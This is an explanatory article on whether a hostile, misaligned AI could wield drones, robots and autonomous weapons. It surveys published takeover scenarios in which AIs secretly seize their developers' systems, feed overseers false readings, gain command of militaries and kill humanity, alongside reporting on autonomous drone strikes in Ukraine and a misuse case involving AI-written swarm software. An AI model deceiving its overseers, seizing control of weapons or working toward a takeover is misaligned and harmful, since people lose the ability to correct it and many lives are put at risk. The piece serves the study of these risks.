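# Drone Swarms, Robots and Autonomous Weapons Under the Command of a Hostile AI

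## What would a hostile AI need in order to kill with drones and robots?

Drones are uncrewed vehicles, most of them aircraft, that armed forces use to watch the enemy, carry supplies and kill. Military robots do similar work on land and at sea. In the wars of the 2020s these machines became cheap and numerous, and software took over part of the work of pilots and analysts, so some researchers have asked what would happen if the software itself acted against people. A computer program needs a machine to hurt anyone by physical force, and people have already built armed drones to do that.

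A hostile AI is a misaligned AI that acts against people, whatever its reason. A misaligned AI is one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the risks of general-purpose AI, describes two ways this can happen, neither of which involves malice. First, developers may reward a stand-in for what they want. In one experiment, feedback on answers made AI systems better at convincing human judges that an answer was correct, but no better at answering correctly. Second, a system may draw the wrong lesson from its training. Researchers trained an AI agent to collect a coin that was always in the same place. When they moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

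A general who orders a massacre by drone is a different problem from a hostile AI, even if software flies every aircraft. In *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) class such cases as misuse, where a person intends the harm, though they expect most real-world risks to mix several causes.

### The machines

The FPV (first-person view) drone is a small, cheap craft that a pilot steers through its onboard camera and often loses in the attack. Ukrainian forces use it widely as a platform they can adapt quickly, according to *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, a March 2025 study from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank. One-way attack drones, such as the Iranian-designed Shahed, are larger and fly long distances to crash into their targets. Loitering munitions wait over an area until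 a target appears; the Israeli Harpy has attacked radar transmitters this way since the early 1990s. Other drones carry no warhead and instead scout or deliver supplies. Bondar (2026) found in *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy* that Russian makers quickly reuse designs that have worked for attack, reconnaissance or cargo.

Military robots on land mostly carry supplies and casualties, but some carry guns. Uncrewed boats attack ships. Some machines that fire by themselves are defensive, such as the warship guns and armoured-vehicle protection systems that shoot down incoming projectiles. Militaries have used these for years, while a person supervises and can call off the attack. Civilian robots carry no weapons, but a self-driving car or a heavy delivery drone can kill by collision.

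### Who picks the target

A remotely controlled drone receives its pilot's commands over a radio, cable or satellite link. If jamming cuts the link, the pilot loses control of the drone.

Automated final approach partly overcomes jamming. A human pilot still chooses the target while the video works, and the drone then tracks it and flies the last stretch alone if the connection fails. The Kyiv Independent, a Ukrainian news outlet, compared the software to the focus tracking in an ordinary digital camera.

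Once someone activates a fully autonomous weapon, it selects and attacks targets without further human action. American military policy classifies weapons by the operator's role in the decision to attack, and the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026) defines the terms. A human is "in the loop" if the weapon attacks only targets an operator has selected, "on the loop" if the operator can watch the weapon and stop it, and "out of the loop" if the weapon needs neither selection nor supervision by an operator. A "fire and forget" missile is only semi-autonomous because the operator chooses the target it chases.

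The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian body that promotes the laws of war, defines autonomous weapons in much the same way. Its *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2026) does not count a weapon as autonomous merely because it navigates by itself or locks on to a pre-set target. The ICRC's definition also doesn't require sophisticated software. It includes landmines, because a mine explodes when something triggers it and no person chooses the victim. The Pentagon's directive excludes mines, and governments have not agreed on a common definition.

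A weapon may also be able to do more than its owners allow. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* gives the example of the Altius, a drone from the American company Anduril. It can execute an entire mission by itself, but Anduril's chief executive said in 2023 that an operator still had to make the final decision to attack. Other armies may be less strict. Bondar judges that Russia has likely fielded a fully autonomous drone in combat. If only a procedure or a software setting keeps a human in the decision, an AI in control of that software might be able to bypass that restraint.

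Swarming is separate from autonomy. A swarm is a group of drones that coordinate with one another, dividing up the work or adjusting to losses as they fly. Two hundred drones flown by two hundred pilots are a mass launch, not a swarm. A swarm can still wait for a human to approve its targets, and a landmine is autonomous even though it doesn't coordinate with anything.

All these categories measure how independently a weapon operates from a human, so they don't fit a hostile AI well, because the AI could be the operator. If an AI flew a remote-controlled drone with no autonomy on board, there would be no human in the loop. Jamming would still cut the drone off from its pilot, as it does when the pilot is human. Onboard autonomy removes that weakness, but a small computer on the drone then makes the decisions, and it may be far less capable than the AI that sent the drone.

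### Routes to control

A hostile AI could gain command of drones and robots by seizing machines that belong to others, being put in command by the owners, or building or acquiring its own.

*Averting a Robot Catastrophe* (Vermeer, Bonds and colleagues, 2025), a paper from the American research organization RAND, warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away" from serving an attacker. Many robots may share one vulnerability, the paper argues, so a capable attacker could seize them together instead of one by one. That attacker might be a state, a criminal or a misaligned AGI (artificial general intelligence, an AI able to do any intellectual task a human can). The paper does not estimate how likely this is. Its worst cases involve robots with high mobility, dexterous hands and enough computing power to run an AGI on board. It expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks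 in most settings, and it does not cover AI-driven robots that an enemy state might build and deploy in war.

An AI that is given command does not need to break into anything, so the harm it could do depends on where people have deployed it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists three features of that setting: how critical the surrounding systems are, what channels the AI has for affecting the world, and which actions it is permitted to take. Command software gathers battlefield information, proposes targets and passes tasks to units and weapons, so an AI inside it could score high on all three, whereas a customer-service chatbot scores low.

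Much of this software officially only advises. The ICRC distinguishes such "decision-support systems" from autonomous weapons, though it lists both among the military uses of AI that carry significant risks. The boundary between advising and acting may not hold. Just Security cites the company Scale AI, whose idea of "agentic warfare" has AI systems planning, testing and executing actions in several steps. Competition adds pressure in this direction, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that it can push organizations to spend less on safeguards such as limits on access and permissions.

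To build or acquire a force, an AI would need finished drones, or the parts and factories to make them, and people or machines to handle them. This looks like the slowest way to begin, because the AI would start with nothing. It could also combine routes. For example, an AI with legitimate command of some machines might use that command to seize others or steer production.

### What an armed force needs

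A hostile AI would need more than control of the machines. Like any armed force, it would have to find its targets, replace its weapons, power and repair its equipment, move that equipment to where it will fight, and keep in contact with it.

People have handed over more of the work of finding targets to AI than any other part. The CSIS study of Ukraine reported that AI had replaced 99 percent of human labour in analysing sound and text for intelligence. It also found that AI systems did not typically find, select and attack targets from start to finish. That assessment dates from early 2025, and Bondar's later evidence makes it partly out of date. Just Security cites the war in Iran, where AI has automated or advised on steps before and after a weapon fires. In most forces, a person still approves the strike.

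Attack drones need constant replacement because each one usually flies only once. Making them depends heavily on people in more than one country, who run the mines, chip plants and assembly lines and handle the explosives. Bondar examined 705 components relevant to AI, such as processors, memory and sensors, from recovered Russian drones. More than half traced to companies headquartered in the United States, despite sanctions, and less than 9 percent came from Chinese companies. Russia has a national programme, a wartime economy and a target of 130,000 large drones a year, yet it still relies on other countries' chips.

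Drones and robots need charged batteries or fuel, and human crews run the power stations, grids and refineries that supply them. Unlike a human army, a hostile AI would also need electricity, cooling and spare parts for the computers it runs on.

Humans still do most repair work. Vermeer and colleagues warn that if robots take over many maintenance jobs, the trained people needed to restore services after an attack might be in short supply. That shift would also make a hostile AI less dependent on human mechanics.

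Small drones have short ranges, so drivers, loaders and ground crews bring them close to where they will operate. Communications also depend on people. A drone with onboard autonomy can finish an attack without a control link, but a commander directing a campaign has to send orders and learn what happened, and technicians maintain the networks and satellites that carry this information.

Everything on the list requires skilled labour. Russia expects to need 1 million drone specialists by 2030, and Bondar considers private drone schools among the most important reasons Russia has absorbed new systems so fast. An AI could plausibly do much of the work those schools teach, since piloting and planning mostly involve processing information. To replace fitters and truck loaders, it would need robots that could do the physical work.

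How much of this a hostile AI would have to provide for itself depends on how it got the machines. If it seized them, they may already be armed and charged, but their owners would stop supplying them once they understood what had happened, so the attack could last only as long as the supplies already on hand. If people had put the AI in command, it might keep its human suppliers for longer, because they would believe they were working for their own side. If it built its own force, it would have to arrange everything from the beginning, although the people it paid or deceived need not know what they were helping to make.

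### Three scales of harm

"Catastrophe" is too vague a word for comparing these possibilities. Vermeer and colleagues call the top level of their scale "catastrophic damage." It includes "multiple mass-casualty events" by organized groups and general warfare by states, but they don't give a death toll for either. Three thresholds make the differences clearer.

A mass-casualty event kills thousands of people. The attacks of September 11, 2001, which killed nearly 3,000, fall toward the bottom of that range.

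Harm on a civilizational scale means killing at least a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people, or ending the functioning of most states and economies. Grey and Segerie also set their threshold for catastrophic risk at roughly a tenth of the world's population, but they count people affected rather than killed, so it is much easier to reach. The 1918 influenza pandemic, one of their historical examples, would not meet the threshold of a tenth killed, since it killed 50 to 100 million of about 1.8 billion people, or some 3 to 6 percent.

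Extinction means that nobody survives. It is narrower than "existential risk", which Grey and Segerie also apply to outcomes in which people survive but permanently lose control of their future.

Most of history's wars had death tolls between the lowest threshold, thousands of deaths, and the next, 800 million. An attack that killed a million people would also fall in this range, far above the first threshold but well short of the second.

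A hostile AI would have to secure more of its own supplies the more people it tried to kill. It might be able to kill thousands using only machines that people had already built, armed and charged. Killing hundreds of millions would probably take a long campaign and a continuing supply of replacement weapons, which survivors would try to stop. If it relied on drones and robots to kill everyone, it would need a force that could keep working with no human mechanics, miners or power-station operators left alive.

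## What part do drones and robots play in published takeover scenarios?

In published scenarios of an AI defeating humanity, robots usually replace human workers before any robot kills anyone. In several well-known scenarios, other weapons cause most of the deaths.

In a takeover, drones and robots could be the main means of killing, pursue people who survive another attack such as a pandemic, police a defeated population, or do the work that keeps the AI running. These roles require very different numbers of machines. A few might be enough to pursue scattered survivors, but guarding billions of people by force would take machines in every town for as long as the people lived.

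### Machines as an army

Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022) that AIs would not need to be cleverer than people to win a war against them. He uses "defeat" to mean that AIs could kill, enslave or forcibly contain everyone. Earlier writers, such as the philosopher Nick Bostrom, had imagined a superintelligence, an AI far beyond human ability, that invents overpowering weapons. Karnofsky instead asks what AIs of roughly human ability could do if there were enough of them. He assumes that they all cooperate against humanity and leaves aside why they would attack.

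Karnofsky's numbers depend on an AI taking far more computing power to train than to run. Drawing on a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he assumes that training the first human-level AI takes 10³⁰ calculations and that running one copy takes 10¹⁴ calculations a second. The computing power used for training could then run one copy for 10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years, which is the same as running 300 million copies for a year each. That many copies would equal about 6 percent of the world's working-age population. The copies could earn money and rent more computers, so he thinks their number could soon reach billions.

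However, each copy resembles a person working remotely, so 300 million copies would not add any robots. Karnofsky replies that AIs could recruit human allies, pay for what they need and control robots and military equipment remotely. He expects people to hand over much of the equipment themselves, because using AI would be profitable. If people tried to switch off the servers, the AIs would need an "AI headquarters", property where they could safely run computers and factories and build drones. Once the headquarters was strong enough, governments might hesitate to attack it, as they hesitate to attack many small countries today.

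In Karnofsky's account, drones and robots fight for the AIs, which might seize them, be put in charge of them or manufacture them. Overwhelming military force is only one of the ways he describes that the AIs could win. They might instead disable everyone else's equipment through its computers, or use extremely powerful weapons such as biological ones. He does not say how many drones any of this would involve.

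In *Stuxnet, not Skynet* (2023), the forum writer Roko argues that fairly simple advances in drones, robots, cyberweapons and bioweapons would be enough to end humanity if a superior strategist directed them. The essay was posted on LessWrong and the Effective Altruism Forum, where people debate AI risk. Roko was answering sceptics such as the economics writer Noah Smith, who saw no plausible way for chatbots to end humanity. Other replies to the sceptics had relied on exotic inventions such as nanotechnology.

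In Roko's story, an AI secretly gains control of the company that made it and then of the systems at rival companies. It feeds them useful advances and persuades people to put robots into the economy. Within a few years the great powers depend on robots for both industry and war, perhaps because the AI has provoked a conflict that speeds up the change. The AI also controls the instruments people would use to check on it, much as the Stuxnet malware showed technicians normal readings while it damaged Iranian centrifuges. Roko offers several possibilities for the final attack, including military drones, a virus, or both, so robots are the main killers in only some versions.

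The ordinary weapons are less important to this argument than they seem. By the time anyone fires them, one AI or a coalition of AIs already runs the leading laboratories, the economy and the armies, and people believe what it tells them. A reader of the essay objected that if humans kept control of the dangerous machines, the last step would never happen. Roko's comparison with the Spanish conquest of the Aztecs doesn't isolate the effect of weapons either, since Roko lists resistance to disease among the Spaniards' big advantages.

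### Machines after a pandemic

The best-known recent scenario is *AI 2027*, published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit led by former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo. It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI turns against its makers. In one of two endings, the company races ahead with that AI, and in mid-2030 a successor system kills almost everyone with biological weapons. Drones then kill only the few survivors. In the AI Futures Project's own summary, the bioweapon alone kills all humans.

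Earlier in the story, in 2028, AIs in the United States and China each warn their own side about the other's new weapons, and American commanders reluctantly take humans out of the loop. By 2029 both countries have large arsenals that include drone swarms. The AIs make a deal with each other instead of fighting, and it is unclear in the story whether the drones that hunt survivors come from those arsenals. The "armies of drones" that later pour out of special industrial zones are there to speed up manufacturing, not to invade.

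*Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025), an academic paper, also pairs drones with a biological weapon. It contains step-by-step diagrams of how six kinds of AI risk could lead to harm. In the diagram for a sudden loss of control, a superintelligent AI creates bioweapons and builds drones, and humanity goes extinct. Chin took this sequence from *AI 2027* and calls it fictitious, so the paper is not an independent source for it. Chin also mentions that autonomous weapons might cause mass casualties without human involvement, but draws no diagram for that.

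How many people the drones would have to kill depends on how well the first attack worked. In *My response to AI 2027*, Vitalik Buterin (2025), a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency network, called the biological attack "far from the slam-dunk" that the scenario describes. He argued that both sides would have powerful AI, so defences would improve too. In *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo (2025) conceded that reality would probably be "a lot less... clean" and could look more like "a messy war", though he still thought humanity's position would be grim by then. If a tenth of humanity survived the first attack, the drones would have about 800 million people left to pursue and would become a main weapon.

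Drones don't play a large part in news coverage of the danger either. In September 2026, Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* listed the feared routes as biological and chemical weapons, a massive cyberattack and the centralization of power.

### Guards and workers

Hardly any published scenarios describe robots policing a defeated population. Karnofsky's definition of defeat includes enslavement and containment, and Roko thinks humans might end up in something like factory farming, but neither explains who would guard them. *AI 2027* comes closest in its account of the year before the attack, when everyone knows the AIs could overpower them. People go along with the AI mainly because it has captured their governments and made them rich, not because robots patrol the streets, and an AI that could bribe or persuade people in this way would need few guards.

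Robot workers, by contrast, are central to both Roko's story and *AI 2027*. Roko writes that "the hard part of killing humanity at this point is automating the economy", and his AI does that first because it would otherwise still need human workers. In *AI 2027*, too, the AI attacks only after it has enough robots. Kokotajlo said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that in the future whoever controls all the AIs "does not need humans."

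Cotra thinks AIs would probably need this independence to cause human extinction. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a conversation with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, she calls an AI "self-sufficient" if it could maintain itself and keep growing after every human had died. An AI that didn't care whether it outlived its victims could attack sooner, but neither Roko nor the AI Futures Project describes one.

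### What the scenarios take for granted

| Scenario | AI ability | Robots available | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | Roughly human, in hundreds of millions of cooperating copies | No number; AIs probably already operate many, but the argument doesn't require it | Human-level AI around 2036; no timetable for the takeover |
| *Stuxnet, not Skynet* | Vastly superhuman | No number; robots already serve the great powers' economies and armies | Flexible; could take 20 years |
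| AI Futures Project | Superintelligent from December 2027 | Starts by converting existing factories; a million new robots a month by the end of 2028 | About two and a half years from superintelligence to the attack |
| Chin | Superintelligent | No number | No timetable |

Only *AI 2027* gives a production figure that anyone can check. At a steady million a month, factories would add 18 million robots between the end of 2028 and mid-2030. If output doubled every year, they would add about 32 million. The AI Futures Project expects faster growth, but the world has roughly 5 billion people of working age. To replace them, the robots would have to be extremely productive or growth would have to become much faster. The AI wouldn't have to replace everyone, though. As one of Roko's readers pointed out, it could ignore food production and medicine and automate only the industries it needed.

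### Who would do the physical work?

Critics object that these scenarios skip over logistics. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted one who said that *AI 2027* does not model the permit fights and competing buyers that delay access to electricity. Another of Roko's readers listed the people a data center depends on, from technicians to power and water workers, and had trouble imagining robots replacing all of them and then repairing one another.

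Lee gives less than a 10 percent chance of self-sufficient AI within 20 years, and his median estimate is 50 years. He says a robot that needs a factory repair every week isn't much use, and that even with a good prototype, it would take 10 to 20 years to produce 100 million or a billion affordable robots. He also worries about knowledge that exists only in workers' heads. He thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared but left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production.

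The AI Futures Project compares the rapid build-up of a robot economy to the Second World War, when countries converted car factories to make planes and tanks. It imagines a similar conversion happening faster under superintelligent managers, and notes that a modern car factory already produces roughly its own weight in cars in less than a year. According to Luisa Rodriguez, who interviewed Kokotajlo for 80,000 Hours, he suggested that AIs could at first coach unskilled workers through construction by phone. He also expected enormous military and economic pressure to build a robot economy before anyone else did.

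Cotra argues that AIs could acquire unwritten knowledge. She expects companies to train them to do valuable factory jobs because it is profitable, and says more capable AIs could work out the rest from textbooks and by trial and error. She thinks self-sufficient AI is more likely than not within 10 years.

These writers account for logistics at least partly, by assuming that humans will willingly do most of the early work because they trust the AI or fear falling behind a rival. That seems plausible for as long as the trust lasts. It leaves open how fast the work could go, and each extra year gives people another chance to discover what they are building. In the discussion of Buterin's critique, the researcher Tom Davidson mentioned delays of several years in rolling out physical infrastructure, and thought that with such delays a well-behaved AI six months behind the hostile one might still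 arrive in time to help.

### A coherent story and a likely one

A scenario can show that a series of events is coherent. If each step is possible, that answers the objection that no mechanism exists, but it doesn't show how likely the whole series is. *Thoughts on AI 2027* (2025), a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), says that *AI 2027* was written by repeatedly imagining the most plausible next step. It warns that this method invites the planning fallacy, the habit of planning a project as if nothing will go wrong. If a story has ten steps and each is 80 percent likely once the previous ones have happened, the chance of the whole story is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11 percent.

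In *AI 2027*, AI matches the best human coders in March 2027, but Kokotajlo himself expects a slower start. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, April 2026) put his median for a similar milestone at mid-2028, earlier than his previous estimate of late 2029. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shortened its forecasts slightly again. *AI 2027* also has OpenBrain dominating the American race. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, Veld (2026) thought the state of the industry made close competition more likely and wrote a new scenario with two rivals only a month behind.

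A takeover is more likely than any single scenario for it, since other sequences of events could end the same way. The AI researcher Abram Demski made this point in reply to Buterin, arguing that a superintelligence would probably find a better method than any that people could devise. The AI Futures Project similarly compares its guesses to predicting the moves of a much stronger chess player. If that is right, *AI 2027* is also weaker evidence about drones, because a superintelligence might use them much more than the scenario describes, or not at all.

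## How much do today's military drones decide for themselves?

In most drone attacks in late 2026, a person still chooses the target. Software often flies part of the route and can steer the drone in the last seconds of the attack. Russia and Ukraine have also tested drones whose software picks the target, and these have reportedly killed at least five people: two soldiers near the Ukrainian city of Bakhmut in 2024 and three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in 2026. Almost all the evidence comes from the Ukrainian side, and it is much stronger for Zaporizhzhia than for Bakhmut.

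This is a quick change from early 2025. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study of Ukraine, said in Nover's *In Ukraine’s AI-enabled war against Russia, humans still call the shots* that people working on the technology at the front had told her they were "so far from real killer robots".

### From launch to strike

In an ordinary attack on a truck by a small drone with an automated final approach, a soldier watching video from a scout drone first notices the truck. A crew prepares and launches the attack drone, and a pilot flies it to the area by camera, although on some models software can fly this leg. The pilot finds the truck on the screen, decides to attack and marks it. Software then keeps the truck in view and steers the drone towards it, even if the pilot's connection fails. Afterwards someone checks the result, usually through another drone's camera.

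In this attack, software steers the drone, while people find the target, decide to hit it and judge what happened. Smith's *Fully Autonomous Killer Drones, update* describes a similar division in the systems he had examined by March 2026. They could navigate alone, keep going under jamming and finish the strike, but a human had to choose the target first. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), the Russian exile outlet's summary of a New York Times investigation, reports that until recently neither army used machine vision on a large scale except during the final approach.

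A person still decides where to send a fully autonomous drone and what kinds of things it should attack, but software searches the area and selects the particular object or person. This removes the only step at which a human looks at the specific target before the attack.

Armies have moved faster with machines that attack other machines. Ukraine began using interceptor drones with human pilots in August 2025. By June 2026 its AI-driven systems had destroyed dozens of Russian drones, according to New York Times reporting reposted in *AI Is Making Ukraine Anti-Drone Systems Faster, More Accurate and Deadlier* (JL, 2026). A wrong decision by an interceptor usually wastes a drone rather than killing a bystander or a friendly soldier, as an attack drone's mistake can.

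Reports of "unmanned" attacks can make autonomy sound more common than it is. *Ukraine bets on battlefield AI as the race for weapons autonomy intensifies* (WTOP, 2026), an Associated Press interview, cites President Volodymyr Zelenskyy as saying that land drones had supported more than 20,000 missions in three months, including a successful attack without any human soldiers. That means no soldiers took part on the ground, but someone may well have been steering the robots from a shelter.

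### Why jamming pushes decisions onto the drone

A jammer drowns out the radio signals between drone and pilot. Jamming tends to be worst near the target, where the enemy has its jammers and the drone is farthest from its pilot. Armies can switch frequencies, but the enemy can jam the new ones too. Armies can also control the drone through a fibre-optic cable, which radio jammers don't affect, but the cable limits the drone's range and may snag or break.

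The remaining option is to make the drone less dependent on the link. Automating the final approach helps only if the connection fails after the pilot has marked a target. A drone that can find its own target could complete the attack even if the connection failed earlier, so an army that has automated the last few seconds of an attack has a reason to automate the search as well.

Armies have reasons besides jamming to make drones more autonomous. A radio link can give away the pilot's position, and pilots are scarce. If each drone needs a trained person's full attention, an army can't attack with more drones at once than it has pilots.

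Commanders who give up the link also cannot call off the attack if a civilian walks into view or their own troops move forward, and they may never learn what the drone hit. This may be part of why Ukraine describes its goal cautiously. "It's not about reaching 100% autonomy, it's about being efficient on the battlefield," the official in the WTOP interview said.

### Libya and Bakhmut

The first widely reported case of an autonomous drone attack has the weakest evidence. In 2021 a United Nations panel of experts wrote that forces allied with the government in Tripoli had used autonomous weapons, including the Turkish-made Kargu-2, against retreating troops during Libya's civil war in 2020. The panel said the weapons could attack without a data connection to an operator. Its report established little more than that one side had such a weapon on the battlefield. Although many news stories called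 this the first killing by an autonomous drone, the panel did not identify anyone who had died in an autonomous attack or show that the drones had been in autonomous mode at the time. The manufacturer said that an operator had to approve each strike.

In June 2026 Alexander Kokhanovskyy, the owner of a Ukrainian drone company, told New Scientist magazine about a test near Bakhmut two years earlier. Small Wars Journal's *Line Crossed?* (2026) reports that ten quadcopters flew towards the front line with instructions to destroy everything they encountered, and that two Russian soldiers died. The journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) places the test near Chasiv Yar, a town west of Bakhmut, in about mid-2024.

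People chose the area, and software did the rest. "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead," Kokhanovskyy said, as quoted in AVBrief's *Ukrainian Autonomous Drone Killed Russian Soldiers*. He added that nobody could see the drones' video or communicate with them after they entered this autonomous mode.

That makes the claim hard to check. If the drones sent nothing back, the count of the dead must have come from another observer, and even an accurate count would not prove which software mode was running. Kokhanovskyy was in a position to know, but he also sells drones. Small Wars Journal reports that he is now building a battery of 64 autonomous interceptors that would need a human only at the last step. Both of its articles on the test include caveats ("if true" and "if confirmed"). The most reasonable reading is that the test probably took place, but that the claim of two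 deaths depends on the maker's word.

It also seems to have been a one-off, since Kokhanovskyy said his company had not repeated it. It therefore doesn't contradict what people at the front told Bondar months later about normal practice.

Landmines had already killed people whom no human selected, but a mine waits for its victim, while these drones reportedly went looking.

### Zaporizhzhia

On July 6, 2026, Russian drones attacked a gas station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia and killed a 19-year-old student and two men. The New York Times published its investigation seven weeks later, as Kramer's *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI*. Its case for full autonomy rests on wreckage that Ukrainian officers, drone experts and forensic investigators examined, and Meduza lists the main findings:

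- The drones carried cameras but had no antennas for contact with an operator.
- The one that killed the three people flew in a group of about six, and none of them was transmitting.
- Each drone whose wreckage the reporters saw contained a small Nvidia computer of a kind that costs a few hundred dollars.
- The computer from the fatal drone was not encrypted. Ukrainian experts said they found terrain images for navigation in it, and code showing what types of target it had been trained to recognize.

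Together these are good evidence that no pilot was steering. A drone that neither sends nor receives cannot show anyone its video, and the code suggests the software was doing more than flying to a fixed point on a map. One side in the war supplied nearly all of the evidence, which is its main weakness. The reporters photographed two other drones from the attack that had failed to explode, but the wreckage of the drone that killed the three does not appear in the article.

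Investigators believe that an operator programmed the drone to fly to the gas station and that its software then picked an object there, such as a fuel tank. The drone doesn't seem to have reached it. According to *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026), an opinion article published just before a UN meeting on such weapons, the operators had selected a category of target rather than a particular victim, and the drone failed to clear a building and exploded near sheltering civilians. If so, it killed three people by accident on its way to the object its software had chosen.

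The case therefore shows that Russia has probably sent drones against a city with no one able to stop them after launch, but it doesn't show that software recognized three people and attacked them. The difference matters for judging the technology, because a drone that hits a building on its way to a stationary tank can't yet be relied on to find and attack people.

The Zaporizhzhia trial was one of several. Ukraine says Russia had been testing such drones there since May. Former defence minister Mykhailo Fedorov confirmed that Ukraine has its own in an interview reposted as Lucorg's *Political Turmoil Will Not Derail Killer Robot Program, Ousted Minister Says*. He described a drone that chooses targets with no radio connection to a pilot. Ukraine had used it in strikes in occupied Crimea but had not mass-produced it, and no one has reported deaths from those strikes.

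### Drone software written with AI

Small teams can now get help with this software from general-purpose AI. In September 2026, the AI company Anthropic described one such team in *Detecting and countering misuse of AI*. Beginning in mid-May 2026, a group in Russia, probably freelancers, used the company's coding tool, Claude Code, to write and test software for an autonomous swarm of FPV attack drones. The group designed the program to coordinate the drones, select targets, including people, and order detonation without human approval. The software classified objects in the camera images as "enemy" or "friendly" and listed Russian equipment as friendly.

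Anthropic says the group tested its work in simulation and loaded some of the code onto real circuit boards. It doesn't report a flight or an attack, and it draws no connection with the Zaporizhzhia drones. The developers said the Russian Ministry of Defence and two state technology programmes had funded them, but Anthropic could not verify this. Eight of the nine accounts it linked to the group had done only ordinary freelance work. Anthropic banned the accounts. The Insider's *Anthropic says it disrupted a Russia-based operation* (2026) covered the case but added no independent evidence, so Anthropic is the only source for what happened on its platform.

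Anthropic writes that the people in its weapons cases already had expertise and access to hardware, and used Claude to build and refine the software. None of these cases involved its most capable models. Jacob Klein, Anthropic's head of threat intelligence, said in Internazionale's *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) that a year earlier the models "just wouldn't be as good" at improving the software of a drone or missile. But code alone doesn't make a working weapon. In another of Anthropic's cases, a group in Yemen used Claude for rocket guidance software, and its test launch appears to have failed.

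In the Russian case, people wanted a weapon and an AI helped them, which is misuse. A misaligned AI doing the same job could write code that didn't do what its users had asked for. The users would have to catch this in testing, because they can't intervene once a drone without a control link has taken off.

### Swarms and mass launches

Most drone light shows are closer to choreography than to swarming, though they look like swarms. A computer plans every drone's path in advance, and if one falls, the others don't rearrange themselves to fill the gap, as the members of a true swarm could.

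By that standard, the best-known autonomous attacks were probably not swarm attacks. Castellanos-Jankiewicz calls the ten quadcopters near Bakhmut a swarm, but Kokhanovskyy's account, in which a drone attacks whatever it sees, would fit ten machines working separately. The Zaporizhzhia drones arrived in waves, and the group of about six that included the fatal drone was radio-silent, so its members could not have exchanged radio messages. That attack looks like a small mass launch of autonomous drones.

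Drone swarming exists on a modest scale. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2025 that Ukrainian troops had used software from a local company, Swarmer, in more than 100 operations. They typically flew three drones at a time and sometimes as many as eight. People picked the target, and the drones decided among themselves when and in what order to attack. The Russian freelancers' project would have combined this coordination with target selection, but it had only reached simulation and bench tests.

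Drones that cannot communicate waste effort. Ten of them may all attack the first truck they find and leave the next nine alone. But to coordinate they need to exchange messages, so swarming brings back some of the vulnerability to jamming that autonomy was supposed to remove.

A hostile AI with working control links might not need swarming software on its drones, because it could coordinate hundreds of simple drones itself from a distance. A human force would need hundreds of pilots and a great deal of radio traffic to do the same. The AI would need onboard swarming software mainly where defenders had cut those links.

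### Control before and after launch

Autonomy would help a hostile AI by removing people who could refuse. Suppose such an AI commanded an army's drones and ordered an attack on a town. With ordinary FPV drones, every pilot would see the target on a screen, and some would stop when they saw families in the street. With drones like those at Zaporizhzhia, the people involved would load a mission and launch the drones. They could still refuse, but they would know much less about the attack. An AI that could already fly remote-controlled drones itself would have no pilots to persuade, so autonomy would mainly give it resistance to jamming.

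The difficulty of telling soldiers from civilians holds back armies that want to obey the law, but it might not hold back a hostile AI. Software can follow the instruction "attack everything in this area" much more easily than "attack only combatants", and Kokhanovskyy says his drones received the first instruction two years ago.

However, a drone with no communications link cannot be given new orders. The Bakhmut quadcopters had no such link in flight, so neither their owners nor an AI that had broken into the command network could have turned them round. Writing about legal responsibility, Castellanos-Jankiewicz argues that once a drone is jammed, the only human input that counts is what people supplied before launch. The same is true of an intruder's input, so to misuse such a drone, a hostile AI would have to gain access to its software, mission or target list while it was still on the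 ground.

This gives defenders more time in one respect, because people can inspect drones in storage but not in flight. It also makes missing a problem more harmful. If a whole fleet runs the same altered software, its owners may discover the problem only after launch, when they can no longer stop the drones in the air. But they would then have a strong reason to ground any that had not yet flown.

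The most useful machine for a hostile AI would combine the two designs, taking new orders whenever it had a connection and carrying on alone when it did not. The Zaporizhzhia drones were built without antennas, but autonomy doesn't require that, and an army that wants to recall its drones has good reason to put antennas on the next ones.

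## How deadly have drones been in recent wars?

Drones cause most of the casualties (killed and wounded combined) among soldiers in the war between Russia and Ukraine. In Sudan, they have become the main documented cause of civilian deaths. Human pilots flew nearly all the small attack drones in the Ukrainian figures, so those figures measure what drones can do with the support of an army.

### Soldiers

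In late October 2026, Ukraine's Defence Ministry said that Ukrainian drones had killed or severely wounded 302,000 Russian soldiers since January. Official figures for September attribute 32,739 of 46,230 Russian casualties, or about 70 percent, to drones (Rushton, 2026, *302,000 Russian soldiers killed or wounded by Ukrainian drones since January*).

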